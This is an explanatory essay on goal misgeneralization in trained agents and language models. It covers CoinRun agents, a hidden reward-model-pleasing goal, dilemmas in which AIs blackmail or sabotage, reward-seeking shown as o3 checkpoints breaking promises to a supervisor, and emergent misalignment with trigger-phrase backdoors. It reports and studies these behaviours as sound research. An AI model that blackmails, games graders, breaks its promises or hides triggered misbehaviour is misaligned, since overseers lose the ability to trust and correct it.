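The agent that runs right and leaves the coin behind comes from a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun from screen pixels. A program generated 100,000 training levels with different obstacles and enemies, and put the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of each. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

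The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of this, because the coin often lies on its route. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall even though the coin was in plain view behind it.

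Both "go right" and "head for the wall" fit this behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that agents could pass through. Agents reached it 114 times, and every time they went through and kept going right.

The training method also used a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So although the critic and the component that chose the moves learned from the same rewards, they came to track different things, and neither tracked the coin.

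Agents ran past the coin much less often in the test when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get it wherever it was. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Those trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere, and they kept relying on position until the cheese's location varied over quite a large region in training.

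The agents played new test levels competently, which rules out a table of complete scenes. Their behavior fits a rule-like goal of going right, but it also fits a set of stored responses to local features of the scenery. Passing through the wall does not distinguish these explanations. The effect of the varied levels does not either, because 2,000 levels with a moved coin could teach the agents many local responses.

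Langosco and colleagues also tested a measure of whether behaviour looks goal-directed. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid of 400 squares. One is an "agent" that heads for a particular square, apart from occasional random moves. The other is a "device", a small table that gives a move for each kind of square it might be facing. Paths that always led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

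The researchers constructed these paths instead of recording them from trained networks. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the measure describes behaviour and not the mechanism behind it. It uses only the paths, so a table that stores a move for each of the 400 squares, all leading to the same corner, would count as an agent.

If a goal is a rule, correcting it may take very little information. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that examined images from 50 test levels, without rewards, and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them, which takes one bit, whereas correcting 81 independent responses, as in the ten-square corridor, would take up to 81 bits. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This result shows only that a network can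 learn from a goal stated as a rule, not that the original agent's goal was a rule.

### A model trained to please its reward model

Researchers can describe a situation to a language model without training it to respond to that situation. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used this to study a hidden goal. They began with invented documents about *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate.

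After training a version of Claude Haiku on these documents, they trained it to act on most of the biases and held out the rest. The model began to act on the held-out biases too. For example, it started following its poems with a rhyme about the poem itself, although it had only read about reward models' preference for such rhymes. A general strategy of doing whatever reward models prefer would explain this result, since a separate habit for each trained bias would not extend to the held-out ones.

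In March 2025 other researchers at Anthropic looked for this strategy inside the model. They found a feature that responds to descriptions of the biases in ordinary text. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried between a user and an assistant, whatever the subject. When they presented the same questions and statements without the conversation format, it was active for only one, a request for a poem. They then inhibited this feature and several related ones:

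| Response | Trained directly? | Normal frequency | With the features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911, after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote, after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |

One would expect this kind of damage from removing a shared step. The same few features affected behaviours that have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly.

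But the model also had a separate habit for chocolate, one of the biases it was trained on. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from features that respond to things like herbs in any recipe, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate, bypassing the bias features. The bias features still had some influence, since suppressing them strongly enough changed the answer to "vegetables". The model therefore had a rule-like goal and a case-like habit that favoured the same answer.

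The model may instead have learned to do whatever those documents described, whether or not reward models scored it highly. To test this, researchers can describe a new bias in the prompt and attribute it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. The difference in how often the Haiku model acted on the bias in these two cases grew by 11 percentage points during training. This supports the view that the model learned a strategy specifically about reward models, though the effect is not large.

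The result also depends on the training method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, training it on 46 biases and holding out five. The model acted on the held-out biases more often after training on pairs of better and worse responses, but less often after training only to imitate the better responses.

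That difference may come from a flaw in the data rather than from the kind of goal each method produces. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove every example where a held-out bias was relevant, but they may have missed some where the response didn't act on the bias. Imitating those responses would teach the model to ignore the held-out biases. When the model trains on pairs of responses instead, usually neither response would act on the held-out bias, so comparing them would teach the model nothing about it. In the test with new biases in the prompt, Llama only slightly preferred those attributed to a reward model, and the difference was within the margin of error.

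### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers have the opposite problem, because they want good behaviour to carry over to situations they did not train on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training:

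| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% or less |

The advice data were about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, and much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give advice. Yet the model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Anthropic used similar dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training,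 it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

Training on similar dilemmas thus mostly changed the model's behavior in cases like those it was trained on. The advice data shared little with the test except the principles involved, so their success is consistent with the model having learned a goal that works more like a rule. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, had a similar effect. In another experiment, these documents and stories about well-behaved AIs together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

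But something other than the principles may explain the improvement. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so advice about ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself. The rewriting may have improved both the reasons and the advice, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Examples full of ethical reasoning may also teach a model to consider its options for longer before acting. That could make it better at applying a criterion it already had, as extra reasoning time did for some models in *Humanity's First Exam*.

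Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the dilemmas when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. A rule-like goal would not depend on a name, so these models may have learned how a particular character behaves, with the principles as part of that character's description.

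Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then trained them all on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could learn different values from those examples, depending on the documents. This is another case of Kripke's problem, because the same examples fit several rules. The documents helped determine which rule each model learned.

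Training for broadly good behaviour has worked better with some models than with others. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness, in realistic scenarios, improved its behaviour on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough to improve newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

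### Reward-seeking

A model that cheats to get a higher score may be following a narrow habit or a general goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward-hacking*, which means getting high reward through actions the designers did not intend, from *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would get high reward and then doing it. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game reward-hacked by going round in circles collecting points, although it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. It might consider rigging a test, decide that a grader would probably notice, and do the task honestly.

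A habit of skipping difficult tests is like an entry in a lookup table, while reward-seeking is more like a general rule. It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour in training which of the two it has learned, because both earn reward. Reward-seeking is also hard to distinguish from the intended goal whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training. They made two copies of each and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other, these preferences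 are reversed.

The test asks the model to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but then the model cannot finish the task without that tool. The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they break the promise:

| What determines the choice | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | Same rate | Same rate | 0 |
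| The leadership's preference | Low | High | Negative |
| The grader's preference | High | Low | Positive |
| Result for an early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Result for a late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

One set of documents would not have been enough, because a model that reads that graders like some behaviour might infer that users like it too, or the documents might just bring that behaviour to mind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the experiment, explains that the researchers set the grader against another authority to limit both effects. Both sets of documents discuss honesty and finishing the task, so subtracting one rate from the other should largely cancel any effect that comes only from mentioning them. Such effects do seem to occur, since both sets made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than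 it had before.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences about programming style, such as whether to write a loop in full or in Python's compact form. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. This is good evidence for something rule-like. The preferences were invented, so the original training could not have included a separate response to each, and the model must have used new information about the grader to choose its behaviour.

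But the rule may not apply everywhere. The size of the trend varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues also describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. A model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only in programming tasks that resemble its training.

They also checked the method on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average difference in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 for the version trained to cheat. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less. So training a model to cheat can produce a general sensitivity to graders, but it may also teach the model little more than a set of tricks.

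The experiment does not show why the model follows the grader. A model that seeks a high score for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid further changes to its goals would both follow the grader while it is present, but they could behave differently once it is removed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

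In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect seen in o3. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so one failed replication does not refute the o3 result. But it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces a general goal of this kind.

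### Whether variety favours reward-seeking

In CoinRun, more varied training levels made the intended goal more likely, because in some of them moving right failed. Variety may not help against reward-seeking. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour in every new environment, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also succeeds in all of them, so adding environments would not favour the intended goal.

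*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning might even make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Testing such ideas requires measuring how traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

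An older formula from evolutionary biology shows how one can calculate the spread of a trait. Let *s* be 1 for responses that show the trait and 0 for the others, and let *w* be the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. Then

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(*w*, *s*),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. Suppose that 20% of responses mention the grader, and a training step makes those responses 1.5 times as likely on average. The frequency rises to 30%, and the covariance is 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is the same ten-point increase.

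This is a simple case of the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in simulated training with a trait that had no effect on reward but tended to occur in better responses. The equation tracked the trait's frequency very closely. If no response shows the trait at the start, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread. The equation also suggests that any trait that becomes common during training, including talk about graders, may have spread only because it accompanied something else that earned reward.

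The argument about variety needs one more assumption, which is that reward for a general strategy in one environment makes the model more likely to use it in the others. Suppose that each environment has its own successful habit, which the model tries 1% of the time, and that it tries reward-seeking 0.01% of the time everywhere. Both earn the same reward when tried. In one pass through N environments, each habit earns reward in only one of them, while reward-seeking earns it in all N:

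- total reinforcement for each habit: 1 × 1%
- total reinforcement for reward-seeking: N × 0.01%

With more than 100 environments, reward-seeking gets more reinforcement than any single habit, even though it started out 100 times rarer. If it had started out 1,000 times rarer, it would have needed more than 1,000 environments. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in its own toy model, where reward-seeking wins if there is enough variety, even if it is very rare at first.

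The calculation works only if reward-seeking is already rule-like. If the model had to learn to pay attention to the grader separately in each environment, reward-seeking would be another local habit and would lose its advantage. The argument explains how training could select a rule instead of a set of cases, but not how the rule arises. The o3 results do not test the argument directly, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run, not runs with different amounts of variety.

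### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour much more broadly than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. On a small set of questions chosen to bring it out, the model gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

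A table of programming habits would not have this effect, since the examples contained nothing about enslaving people. But the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it, because a model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class wrote similar code without becoming broadly misaligned. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

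Later work found the same effect after training closer to what companies do. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Developers can reduce the effect by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, which makes cheating less of a departure from what they want. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour.

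A change of character explains emergent misalignment better than a rule-like or case-like goal does. The misalignment is not clearly rule-like, because most of the insecure-code model's answers were normal, even to the selected questions, and the bad ones did not serve any common purpose. It is not case-like either, because the change extended far beyond the training examples. A language model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, and examples of deceptive coding may make it imitate a malicious one more often. Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this in 2025, when they identified a feature associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

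The feature is shared across many responses, like the features for reward-model biases, so changing it affects many of them. But a shared feature can influence the tone and content of many answers without representing any outcome for the model to bring about. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The model then misbehaved across other subjects too, but only when the phrase was present, so a test that never used the phrase would have missed this change.
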